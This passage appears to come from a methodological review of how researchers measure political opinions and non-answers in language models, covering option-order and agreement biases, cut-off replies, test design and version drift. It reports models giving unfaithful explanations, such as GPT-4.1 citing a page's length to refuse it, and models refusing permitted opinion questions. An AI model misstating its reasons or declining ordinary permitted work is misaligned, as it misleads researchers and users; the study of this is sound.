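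Opinion items resemble the second situation more than the first, since no option is correct. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options for every run and found only small position effects on questions with five options. On the two-option arms control questions, however, Llama 4 Maverick chose the second option 65% of the time and cooperation 52% of the time. These figures imply that it would have chosen cooperation about 68% of the time if cooperation had always been listed second, and about 37% if it had always been listed first. A study with a fixed order could therefore have reported a clear majority for or against cooperation, depending on the order it used.

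Shuffling the options also affects how to interpret Jensen and colleagues' consistency figures. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the prompts about nuclear escalation. They describe these as repeated runs of the same prompt, but the order of the options changed each time. The 43% therefore reflects both random variation from sampling at temperature 1 and any effect of the order, so it probably understates how consistent the answers would be if the order stayed fixed.

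The direction of the bias is hard to predict. When *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for half of its samples, the average answer moved about 0.20 towards the later options, on a scale from 0 to 1. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead found a preference for the letter A, even when A was not the first option. Researchers therefore have to vary the letters as well as the positions. Survey software such as *QSTN* (2025) can do this automatically.

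Asking a model to reason first is a less reliable remedy. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the phrase "Let's think step by step" greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that written reasoning made the estimated bias three to fifteen times as large in four small models, and reversed its direction in one of them. The results may differ because the first paper used tasks with correct answers and the second used economic choices without any. Reasoning can lead a model to a correct answer, but on a matter of preference it may only justify the option the model already favoured. *GYROval* concludes that changing the order is the only workable remedy for models that researchers reach through a provider's interface.

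### A model that agrees with both a statement and its negation

Suppose a model agrees with "Highways should have a general speed limit" in 80% of runs, and with "Highways should not have a general speed limit" in 80% of runs too. The first result alone would look like firm support for a speed limit.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use a method from personality research to separate the two influences. If *a* is the share of runs that agree with the statement and *n* the share that agree with its negation, their formulas become

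support for the limit = ½ + (*a* − *n*)/2

agreement bias = (*a* + *n*)/2 − ½

A real position pushes *a* and *n* in opposite directions, while a habit of agreeing pushes both up.

| Agrees with the statement | Agrees with the negation | Corrected support | Agreement bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 50% | +30 points |
| 90% | 60% | 65% | +25 points |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 0 |
| 30% | 30% | 50% | −20 points |

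In the first row, the corrected support is 50%, so the apparent preference for a speed limit disappears. This would happen if the model agreed automatically in 60% of runs and responded to the content in the other 40%, splitting evenly. Of every 100 runs, 80 seemed to support the limit, and 60 of those would be automatic agreement.

The model in the second row agrees with each statement more than half the time, so it would count as contradictory on a simple test. But it agrees much more often with the statement in favour of the limit, which is some evidence of a preference.

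At temperature 0, the model in the first row would agree with both statements in nearly every run, so its repeat stability would be almost perfect.

Causes other than agreement bias could also produce the 80/80 result. A model that tends to choose the first option would produce it if "agree" came first. So would a model that supports the limit in 80% of runs but fails to process the word "not". Three further prompts distinguish these cases.

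| Cause | "Disagree" listed first | "Highways should remain free of a speed limit" | "Should highways have a limit or remain free of one?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of agreeing | Still agrees with both, 80% | Agrees, 80% | About even |
| Preference for the first option | Agrees with both, 20% | Agrees, 80% | Follows the order of the two policies |
| Overlooked "not" | Still agrees with both, 80% | Agrees, 20% | Chooses the limit, 80% |

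In the table, "agree" comes first unless otherwise noted, and each model has only one of these faults. Real models may have more than one.

### Do models agree too readily, as people do?

People tend to agree with survey statements whatever their content. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models for this tendency and four others known from surveys of people, including a preference for options near the top of a written list and a tendency to treat "forbid" as stronger than "not allow". The researchers took Pew Research Center questions, wrote a changed version of each, and collected 50 answers per question.

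No model reproduced all five human patterns. Every model also changed its answers when the researchers introduced typing errors or scrambled letters, which hardly affect people. Post-training made the Llama 2 models less sensitive to the changes that influence people, but more sensitive to the scrambled text. A researcher therefore can't correct a model's answers with adjustments from human surveys.

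Tjuatja and colleagues repeated every prompt until they got a valid answer letter, so their study provides little evidence about non-answers. They tried GPT-4 but left it out because it rarely gave a valid letter.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, studied agreement in more depth, using 37,975 question variations about legal texts. A typical question was whether a contract clause was valid. Braun worded it as a neutral choice between "valid" and "void", as a yes-or-no question, and with the phrases "Do you agree" and "Do you disagree". Braun concludes that, in English, models prefer the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement.

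Braun's counts don't support that conclusion when we apply the formula for the speed-limit example to the English answers. A model with a bias toward "no" would answer yes to fewer than half of the "agree" and "disagree" questions combined.

| Model | Yes to "Do you agree" | Yes to "Do you disagree" | Bias towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | +13 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | +10 points |
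| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | +14 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | +15 points |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −1 point |

Four of the five models lean towards "yes", and GPT-4o hardly leans at all. The difference comes from the baseline. In reply to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", "no" means that the clause is valid, but Braun compared the number of these replies with the number of "void" answers to the neutral question. "Do you disagree" is also awkward wording, so some of the extra "yes" answers may be misreadings.

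*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong preferences for "yes" in some models and for "no" in others, including current reasoning models, so no single correction can work for all models. The two models that rejected nearly every Swiss proposal in Barmettler's study may have a preference for "no". Macmillan-Scott and colleagues added free-text answers to their political questionnaire partly because an agree-or-disagree scale can bias answers toward agreement.

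### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Many studies of open models compare the probabilities of A, B, C and so on as the first token of the reply and record the most likely letter, without generating the full reply. This assumes the reply would have begun with that letter, but a chat model may begin with a word such as "Sure".

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared models' most likely option letter with their written answer on 414 Pew questions about public issues. It tested six Llama 2 and Mistral models, with the options for each question in ten different orders. For the smallest Llama 2 model, the letter and the written answer differed in up to 66% of cases. This model's refusal rate reached 51%, and relying on the letter probabilities meant counting many of these refusals as opinions. Refusals explained only part of the mismatch.

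Adding a sample question with "Answer: C" to the prompt widened the mismatch between the model's most likely first letter and its written answers. With the sample, the most likely first letter for the largest Llama 2 model was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. The sample question had no content, so the model was probably copying the pattern.

In five of the six models, written answers also varied less when the order of the options changed. Refusals may explain part of this difference, because a model that declines a question under every order counts as perfectly consistent. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust, and advises against relying on first-token probabilities alone.

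These are old models, and larger ones had fewer mismatches. The problem remains relevant for open models, where researchers can still use the method. As a simple check, they can have the model write full replies to a sample of items, then report how often the two methods agree.

If researchers use the written reply, the risk is instead that the parser misreads it. On replies from five of the models, a program that searched for the text of the options identified the model's answer correctly only 55% of the time. A classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on about 1,000 labelled replies reached 99%, though only on replies from the same models.

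Shuffling the answer options can also cause errors, because the software has to translate each letter back into its meaning. In one worked example in the paper by Jensen and colleagues, a military operation is labeled "no intervention" and taking no action is labeled "high intervention". This may be only a misprint in the appendix, but the same swap in the data would reverse the result without producing any invalid outputs.

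### Empty and cut-off replies from reasoning models

A researcher who wants a one-word answer may set a limit of 10 or 20 tokens to save money. This works for a model that answers at once, but a reasoning model first generates hidden tokens that count towards the same limit.

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, this hidden reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. If it uses up the limit, the researcher pays for the reasoning but receives no text. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first.

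Cut-off replies may not be spread randomly across a questionnaire. If a model reasons longer about abortion than about highways, a length limit that is slightly too low will remove mostly answers on abortion. The result would look like a restriction on the topic, and running the same prompt again would often produce the same pattern.

The interfaces return status fields that help to identify the cause:

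- **OpenAI** sets the status to "incomplete" and gives "max_output_tokens" as the reason when a reply reaches the limit. Another field shows how many tokens went to reasoning.
- **Anthropic** returns a "stop_reason". As Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains, "end_turn" marks a reply that ended normally, "max_tokens" one that reached the limit, and "refusal" one that a safety classifier stopped. A further field names the category of the policy involved.
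- **Google** returns a "finishReason". Google Cloud lists "STOP" for a normal ending, "MAX_TOKENS" for the limit, and "SAFETY", "BLOCKLIST" and "PROHIBITED_CONTENT" for blocked text. "RECITATION" means that the text may copy a source, which has nothing to do with neutrality.

These fields are easy to lose. Anthropic returns a classifier's refusal as a successful response, so a script that looks only for errors will store it as an ordinary reply. Google's text field is empty when a filter blocks a streamed reply. If the researcher saves only the text, a filtered reply and one that ran out of tokens both appear as a blank cell.

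The fields that record why a reply ended are also imperfect. *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a user report on OpenAI's developer forum, describes tests in which the reason was always missing from GPT-5's cut-off replies but present in a smaller model's. Comparing the number of tokens used with the limit catches such cases. Claude's "refusal" code covers only replies that a classifier stopped. When Claude writes that it would rather not share an opinion, the reply presumably ends with the usual "end_turn" code, so counting "refusal" codes would miss most of the refusals that matter for a questionnaire.

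When a classifier refuses a request, Anthropic advises developers to retry it on another Claude model, and for most current models its servers can do this automatically. This is useful in a product, but it can harm an audit by recording answers from two models under one model's name. The replacement answers would also be concentrated on the most sensitive items.

In the nuclear policy study, Jensen and colleagues allowed 10,000 tokens per reply and counted refusals separately from failures, such as replies that hit the limit or never reached a decision. Among 380,560 replies they found 6 refusals and 223 failures, and 212 of the failures came from one model, GLM-4.7. If they had counted both as refusals, GLM-4.7 would have appeared to refuse 217 times instead of 5.

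One of the failures in the nuclear study was a complete reply. DeepSeek answered "D" to a question that offered only A, B and C, and explained that D stood for diplomatic and economic measures. The software was right to reject the letter, but the reply contains a clear position.

### Does inconsistency show that a model has no view?

According to Alali and colleagues, Lunardi and co-authors argue that a model that holds a political position should keep it when the wording changes. On this view, if the answers change, the model may not understand the concepts involved, and calling it biased would be a mistake. Consistent answers may indicate a real leaning.

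Inconsistent answers are weaker evidence that a model has no position than this suggests, because a model with a position can still answer inconsistently or have its answers misread. A parser can misread half of the replies from a model that always supports the speed limit. A model can also have a moderate preference and a strong habit of agreeing, like the one that agreed with the statement 90% of the time and with its negation 60% of the time. People also change their answers when the wording changes, and survey researchers do not usually conclude that those people have no opinions.

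Consistent answers pose the larger problem, because a steady response bias can look just like a view. Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models and large groups of people 29 tests of personality and risk-taking. On tests that word nearly all their items in the same direction, so that agreement almost always raises the score, the models' answers had a Cronbach's alpha between 0.85 and 0.96. Alpha is a standard measure of how closely the items in a test go together, and psychologists would normally accept values this high as evidence of a single trait. On tests with equal numbers of items in each direction, the models' consistency fell to about zero.

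On the personality questionnaire, response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. The bias was also stable within similar questionnaires, so repeating the test would have produced the same false profile. Commercial models were less affected than open ones, but the two kinds of item still gave noticeably different profiles for Claude Opus and GPT-5.4.

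These percentages describe differences between models, so a strong trait shared equally by all 56 would contribute nothing to them. Meyer and colleagues found that most models scored near the middle of each trait after they removed the bias, but they warn against concluding that models have no dispositions. Many items, such as one about liking parties, make little sense for a program. Political items may work better, because a model can assess a speed limit without having driven a car.

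If most statements in a political questionnaire lean the same way, a model that tends to agree with them whatever their content can appear to hold coherent views across issues.

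## A test design that can separate the explanations

A neutrality rule, a gap in the training data and a preference for the last option on a list can all produce the same non-answer rate. To tell them apart, a researcher has to compare rates under conditions where the explanations predict different results.

### A crossed design

In a crossed design, every version of one feature appears with every version of the others. The invented study in this section uses 20 statements about asylum policy, each paired with a harmless statement of the same form:

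- "Asylum seekers should receive a work permit as soon as they apply."
- "Library visitors should receive a borrowing card as soon as they apply."

The model can choose "agree", "disagree" or "no answer". Each statement comes in three wordings, two languages and two option orders, one with "no answer" last and one with the list reversed. Ten runs of every combination give 120 answers per statement and 4,800 per model.

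The harmless statements serve the same purpose as Timoneda's question about pizza, but there are more of them and they have the same form as the political statements. They should also be statements that people disagree about. If opinion is divided on work permits but nearly everyone agrees about library cards, a gap between the two could come from the disagreement rather than the politics. Adding a few political statements that hardly anyone disputes, such as support for secret ballots, helps separate the two causes.

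Each statement needs its own fresh conversation, and every condition should run on every day of the study. Vasilyev shuffled the items once a day and used the same order for both of that day's runs. On a scale from −5 to +5, scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. The new order is the most likely reason, but Vasilyev acknowledges that this design cannot fully separate the effect of the order from the effect of the day.

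### Comparing training stages and access routes

For some open models, such as OLMo 3, researchers can run the questionnaire on versions saved before and after post-training. Non-answers that appear only in the later version come from post-training, but the cause could be a deliberate rule, examples copied from another company's chatbot, or a side effect of raters' preferences. Models without post-training often ignore the answer format, so researchers need to count invalid outputs separately. Otherwise, post-training might seem to make a model more willing to answer when it has only taught the model to follow the format.

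For a commercial model, the closest substitute is to send the same prompts through the programming interface (API) and the consumer app. Apps add a system prompt and filters, and many also have memory features, which carry information about the user from one chat to the next (Metaxa and Engler, *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, 2026). The researcher should therefore switch memory off or use temporary chats.

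If the non-answers occur only in the app, adding the app's system prompt to the API requests tests the effect of the prompt alone. This is possible for Claude because Anthropic publishes its apps' system prompts. Isolating the cause is harder when the model may also differ. Hanna and Hanna queried LLaMA 4 through both Meta's app and a third-party website to look for the effects of added filters and settings, but the website's version was a preview, so the two may not have been the same model.

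Testing a moderation filter separately from the model can prevent a serious misreading of why content was blocked. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues, and also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation filter. On topics heavily censored in China, the filter flagged 5.2% of the pages, most often for violence, while GPT-5 declined to repeat only 0.4%. If ChatGPT combines the model and the filter, as earlier research suggests, a user could easily mistake a rule about violence for a restriction on Chinese politics.

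Even an API may include a filter. DeepSeek's API often returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of a reply, so a refusal through an API may not come from the model itself.

### What each explanation predicts

One explanation in the table is a general habit of claiming to have no opinions, which post-training can produce without any rule about politics. The last column lists the explanations that each comparison cannot separate.

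| Comparison | Rule against political opinions | Government restriction | Divided or missing training text | General no-opinion habit | Fault in format or software | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political and harmless statements | More non-answers on all political topics | More non-answers on restricted topics | More variable answers on affected topics | Similar rates | Similar rates | Habit and fault |
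| New wording or option order | Non-answers remain | Non-answers remain | Answers may change | Non-answers remain | Non-answers may disappear | Rule, restriction and habit |
| Second language | Non-answers remain | One language may have more | Positions may differ | Non-answers remain | Rates may change with the translation | Rule and habit; restriction and fault |
| Repeated runs | Mostly non-answers | Mostly non-answers | Mixed positions | Mostly non-answers | Depends on the fault | Rule, restriction and habit |
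| Before and after post-training | Non-answers appear afterwards | Non-answers mostly appear afterwards | Variation exists before | Non-answers appear afterwards | Often more invalid outputs before | Rule, restriction and habit |
| API and app | App may have more | App may have more | Similar results | Similar results | Results may differ | Rule and restriction; text and habit |

A developer's rule and a government restriction predict nearly the same results, so the best way to separate them is to vary the topic or the country in the question. Differences between languages are weaker evidence, even when they are as large as in Urman and Makhortykh's study, cited by Timoneda, where Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English.

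These predictions assume a single cause. A model may have both a general tendency to decline and a specific restriction, and the invented results below show how one can hide the other.

### Three invented results

Models A and B both decline 80% of the asylum statements. The difference in their behaviour appears only in the harmless statements. For two non-answer rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each based on *n* independent observations, the 95% margin of error for the difference is

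margin = 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

| Model | Asylum | Harmless | Difference | Interval if all 2,400 answers per group are independent | Interval if only the 20 statements are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 3 to 7 | −21 to 31 |
| B | 80% | 5% | 75 points | 73 to 77 | 55 to 95 |

The narrow intervals are misleading if a model treats all versions of a statement alike. In that case, Model A has declined 16 of 20 asylum statements and 15 of 20 harmless ones, and a difference of one statement could easily be chance. Real data will usually fall between these extremes. A simple solution is to calculate the difference within each pair of statements and base the interval on how much it varies across the 20 pairs. Extra runs would hardly narrow the interval, but using 100 pairs would shrink the wider margin for Model A from 26 points to about 12.

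#### Model A declines almost everything

Model A's results weaken every explanation that depends on politics, including a neutrality rule, a government restriction and divided opinion on asylum. A general habit of giving no opinion, or a fault in the test, fits the results better. A developer could still have caused the habit deliberately, with a rule that the model should never claim any preferences.

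The small difference does not rule out a political restriction as well. Suppose the habit makes the model decline 75% of all statements, and a separate rule makes it decline half of the asylum statements. If the two work independently, the rule adds only half of the remaining 25%, or 12.5 points, which raises the non-answer rate on asylum to 87.5%. The rule would have been obvious on its own, but an increase of this size is well within the wider interval for Model A. Detecting it requires a task that does not trigger the habit, such as writing a one-sided essay.

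#### Model B declines only the asylum statements

Model B's results make the general habit and most technical faults less likely explanations, because a broken parser or an unsuitable answer format should also have affected the answers about library cards. A token limit could still be responsible if the model reasons longer about asylum.

Divided training text also explains Model B's refusals poorly, since it would produce changing positions more than refusals. The remaining explanations are a developer's rule, a government restriction and a side effect of post-training. Testing other political topics would help distinguish them. If Model B also declines statements about taxes and highways, a rule covering politics in general becomes more likely. If it answers those, the cause must be specific to asylum, such as a filter for hateful content that is triggered by words about migrants.

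#### Model C declines when "no answer" comes last

Model C chooses "no answer" for 80% of the asylum statements when that option is last and for 10% when it is first. The difference is 70 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 48 to 92 even when only the 20 statements are treated as independent. Its results for the harmless statements are almost the same. A neutrality rule should produce non-answers in either order, so most of these non-answers probably come from a preference for the last option.

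In the reversed list, "agree" comes last, so the same tendency to choose the last option would turn most of Model C's non-answers into agreement. A researcher who used only the reversed order would have a nearly complete data set, but the answers would reflect the order of the options rather than a view on asylum.

If the order of the options affected only the answers to the asylum statements, the result could reflect a gap in the training text as well as the design of the list. An option's position in the list tends to decide the answer when a model has no clear preference between the options themselves.

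### Why a model's own reason is weak evidence

All three models might explain a non-answer with "I have no political opinions." This reason is too narrow for Model A, which also declines to discuss library cards. It does not fit Model C, which readily agrees when the options are reversed. It does fit Model B's behaviour, but the sentence could have come from a developer's rule, a system prompt or replies copied from another chatbot.

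Researchers disagree about how much to trust such self-explanations. The best evidence in their favour comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and asked for an answer and an explanation. Five other models then predicted how the first model would answer a slightly different question, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure was

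gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, and 0 means it did not help. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, so their explanations contained information about how they would behave. These explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer.

But in about 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, contradicting a principle that would have sounded convincing to anyone who had seen only the first answer.

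The evidence on whether better models explain themselves more accurately is mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input to change their own prediction, then checked whether the edit worked. Each doubling of model size was associated with a 12-point increase in success. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend in small open models but no clear trend among commercial models.

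Explanations of refusals have another problem, because a model can predict that it will refuse without being able to identify the cause. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse 300 requests on sensitive subjects such as weapons and fraud, then sent the same requests in new conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted correctly 95.7% of the time. On requests that it sometimes refused and sometimes answered, its accuracy fell to about 78%, and GPT-5.2's fell to between 66% and 69%. Those borderline requests matter most in a study of unstable answers. A model could also predict a refusal correctly whether a rule, a habit or a filter-like reaction to certain words caused it.

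Dai and colleagues provide more direct evidence on the reasons models give for refusing. GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason in 69.8% of its refusals. When it declined to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, one reason it gave was the page's "extraordinary length". The page was longer than 97% of the others, but GPT-4.1 had repeated longer ones on more than 380 occasions. Length may have made a refusal more likely, but it cannot have been the whole reason.

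*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) offers some evidence about what happens inside open models when they refuse. It describes a commitment to decline that is shared across types of refusal and then takes a form specific to each type. If political refusals work similarly, the reason given in the reply may reflect the type of refusal more than what triggered it.

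A model's stated reason for declining is most useful as a prediction to test. If a model says it declines because it has "no political opinions", and that is the real reason, it should answer the harmless statements and write a political essay on request. Researchers can also ask the model what change to the prompt would make it answer, then make that change. They should collect the reason over several runs, since *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can explain the same decision differently each time.

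### Changes between versions

The best-known example of a sudden rise in non-answers occurred between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave both versions 1,506 opinion poll questions with the instruction "Pick the best single option". The March version answered 97.6% of them and the June version 22.1%. When asked about America's future importance in the world, the March version chose an answer, while the June version replied that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions.

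That reply suggests a new rule or habit regarding opinions. Chen and colleagues considered another explanation, that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. When they told it not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model", the March version complied 74% of the time and the June version 19%. When they asked for a yes-or-no answer in square brackets, compliance fell further, from 99.5% to 0.5%. This drop exaggerates the problem, because the June version did use brackets and its only departure was to capitalise the word inside them.

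Harmless questions in the same format would have helped to separate the two explanations. If the June version had still picked a favourite fruit or colour, a general failure to follow instructions could not have explained why it did not answer the opinion poll.

GPT-3.5 answered almost every question in both March and June, but 27% of its answers changed between the two months, which a response rate would not show. Two runs of the same version differed in only 2.8% of answers in March and 7.0% in June, so most of the change came from the new version.

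#### Why the date does not identify the cause

Public debate is unlikely to explain a sudden increase in non-answers on the day of a release, since the text on the web does not change overnight. The company has changed something, but a release can combine new training data, different post-training, another system prompt, new filters and new default settings, all taking effect at once.

Vasilyev's data on Mistral's chatbot show how hard it is for an outsider to tell why a chatbot's answers changed. On 27 September 2026, the app began moving Vasilyev's account to a new version. From that day, the chatbot's comments on political actions were about three times as long, its confidence fell by more than one point out of five, and its scores became milder. The old version's documentation named the family of reasoning models that version used, but the new version's documentation did not name its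 model. The shift could therefore have come from another model, new instructions or both.

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) sent questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. GPT-4o's answers shifted on 2 October, when the name "GPT-4o" began to point to a newer checkpoint. This identifies the new checkpoint as the source of the shift, but not which part of its training caused it.

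Another shift, on 3 September, affected several Claude and GPT models at once and has no known explanation. Two competing companies seem unlikely to have changed their models on the same day, so researchers who see a shift like this should also check what the tests have in common, such as the software that sends the questions.

Answers also change over longer periods. *Changing Tunes* tracked answers to 200 political questions for 36 weeks and found that they drifted slightly to the right and became more hedged. The shifts often coincided with new model releases from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

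#### One run before and a hundred after

Regular monitoring can detect a change, but repeated runs are needed to confirm it. In the study by Dai and colleagues, GPT-5 refused none of the pages on abortion until early September 2025, when its refusal rate rose to 20%, an increase of only two pages. Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication that same week, and GPT-4.1's refusal rate soon reached 30%.

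Dai and colleagues then sent four of the pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 of the 100 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular tests.

The refusals were clearly related to the topic, and Dai and colleagues conclude that they probably became more common. The evidence for an increase is weaker than the evidence for the refusals themselves, because each earlier test had only one run per page. A page that a model refuses 75% of the time will look acceptable in one run out of four. The follow-up also did not test GPT-5, where the increase first appeared. Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that the timing cannot prove that the Texas debate caused the increase.

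To distinguish the effects of a new model from those of a new product, researchers can rerun all the political and harmless items on an older version through the API. If the old version behaves as before but the app does not, the cause lies in the product or in a switch to another model. This test is possible only while the company still offers the old version, and xAI has withdrawn the one in Timoneda's comparison.

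### Reporting checklist

A study of unstable answers or non-answers should report:

- **Access:** the model name, the date of every run, whether it used the API or the app, and all known settings, including system prompt, memory and search.
- **Materials:** every political and harmless item, with its paraphrases, translations and option orders.
- **Non-answers:** the labelling rules, and first-attempt counts for each class and item, with invalid outputs and error codes kept separate.
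- **Comparisons:** results for each wording, order and language before averaging, with intervals that reflect the number of items as well as the number of runs.
- **Stated reasons:** how often the model gave each reason, and whether its behaviour matched.
- **Changes over time:** repeated runs of the same items before and after a suspected change, including the harmless ones.
- **Remaining explanations:** which causes the results weaken, and which ones predict the same results.
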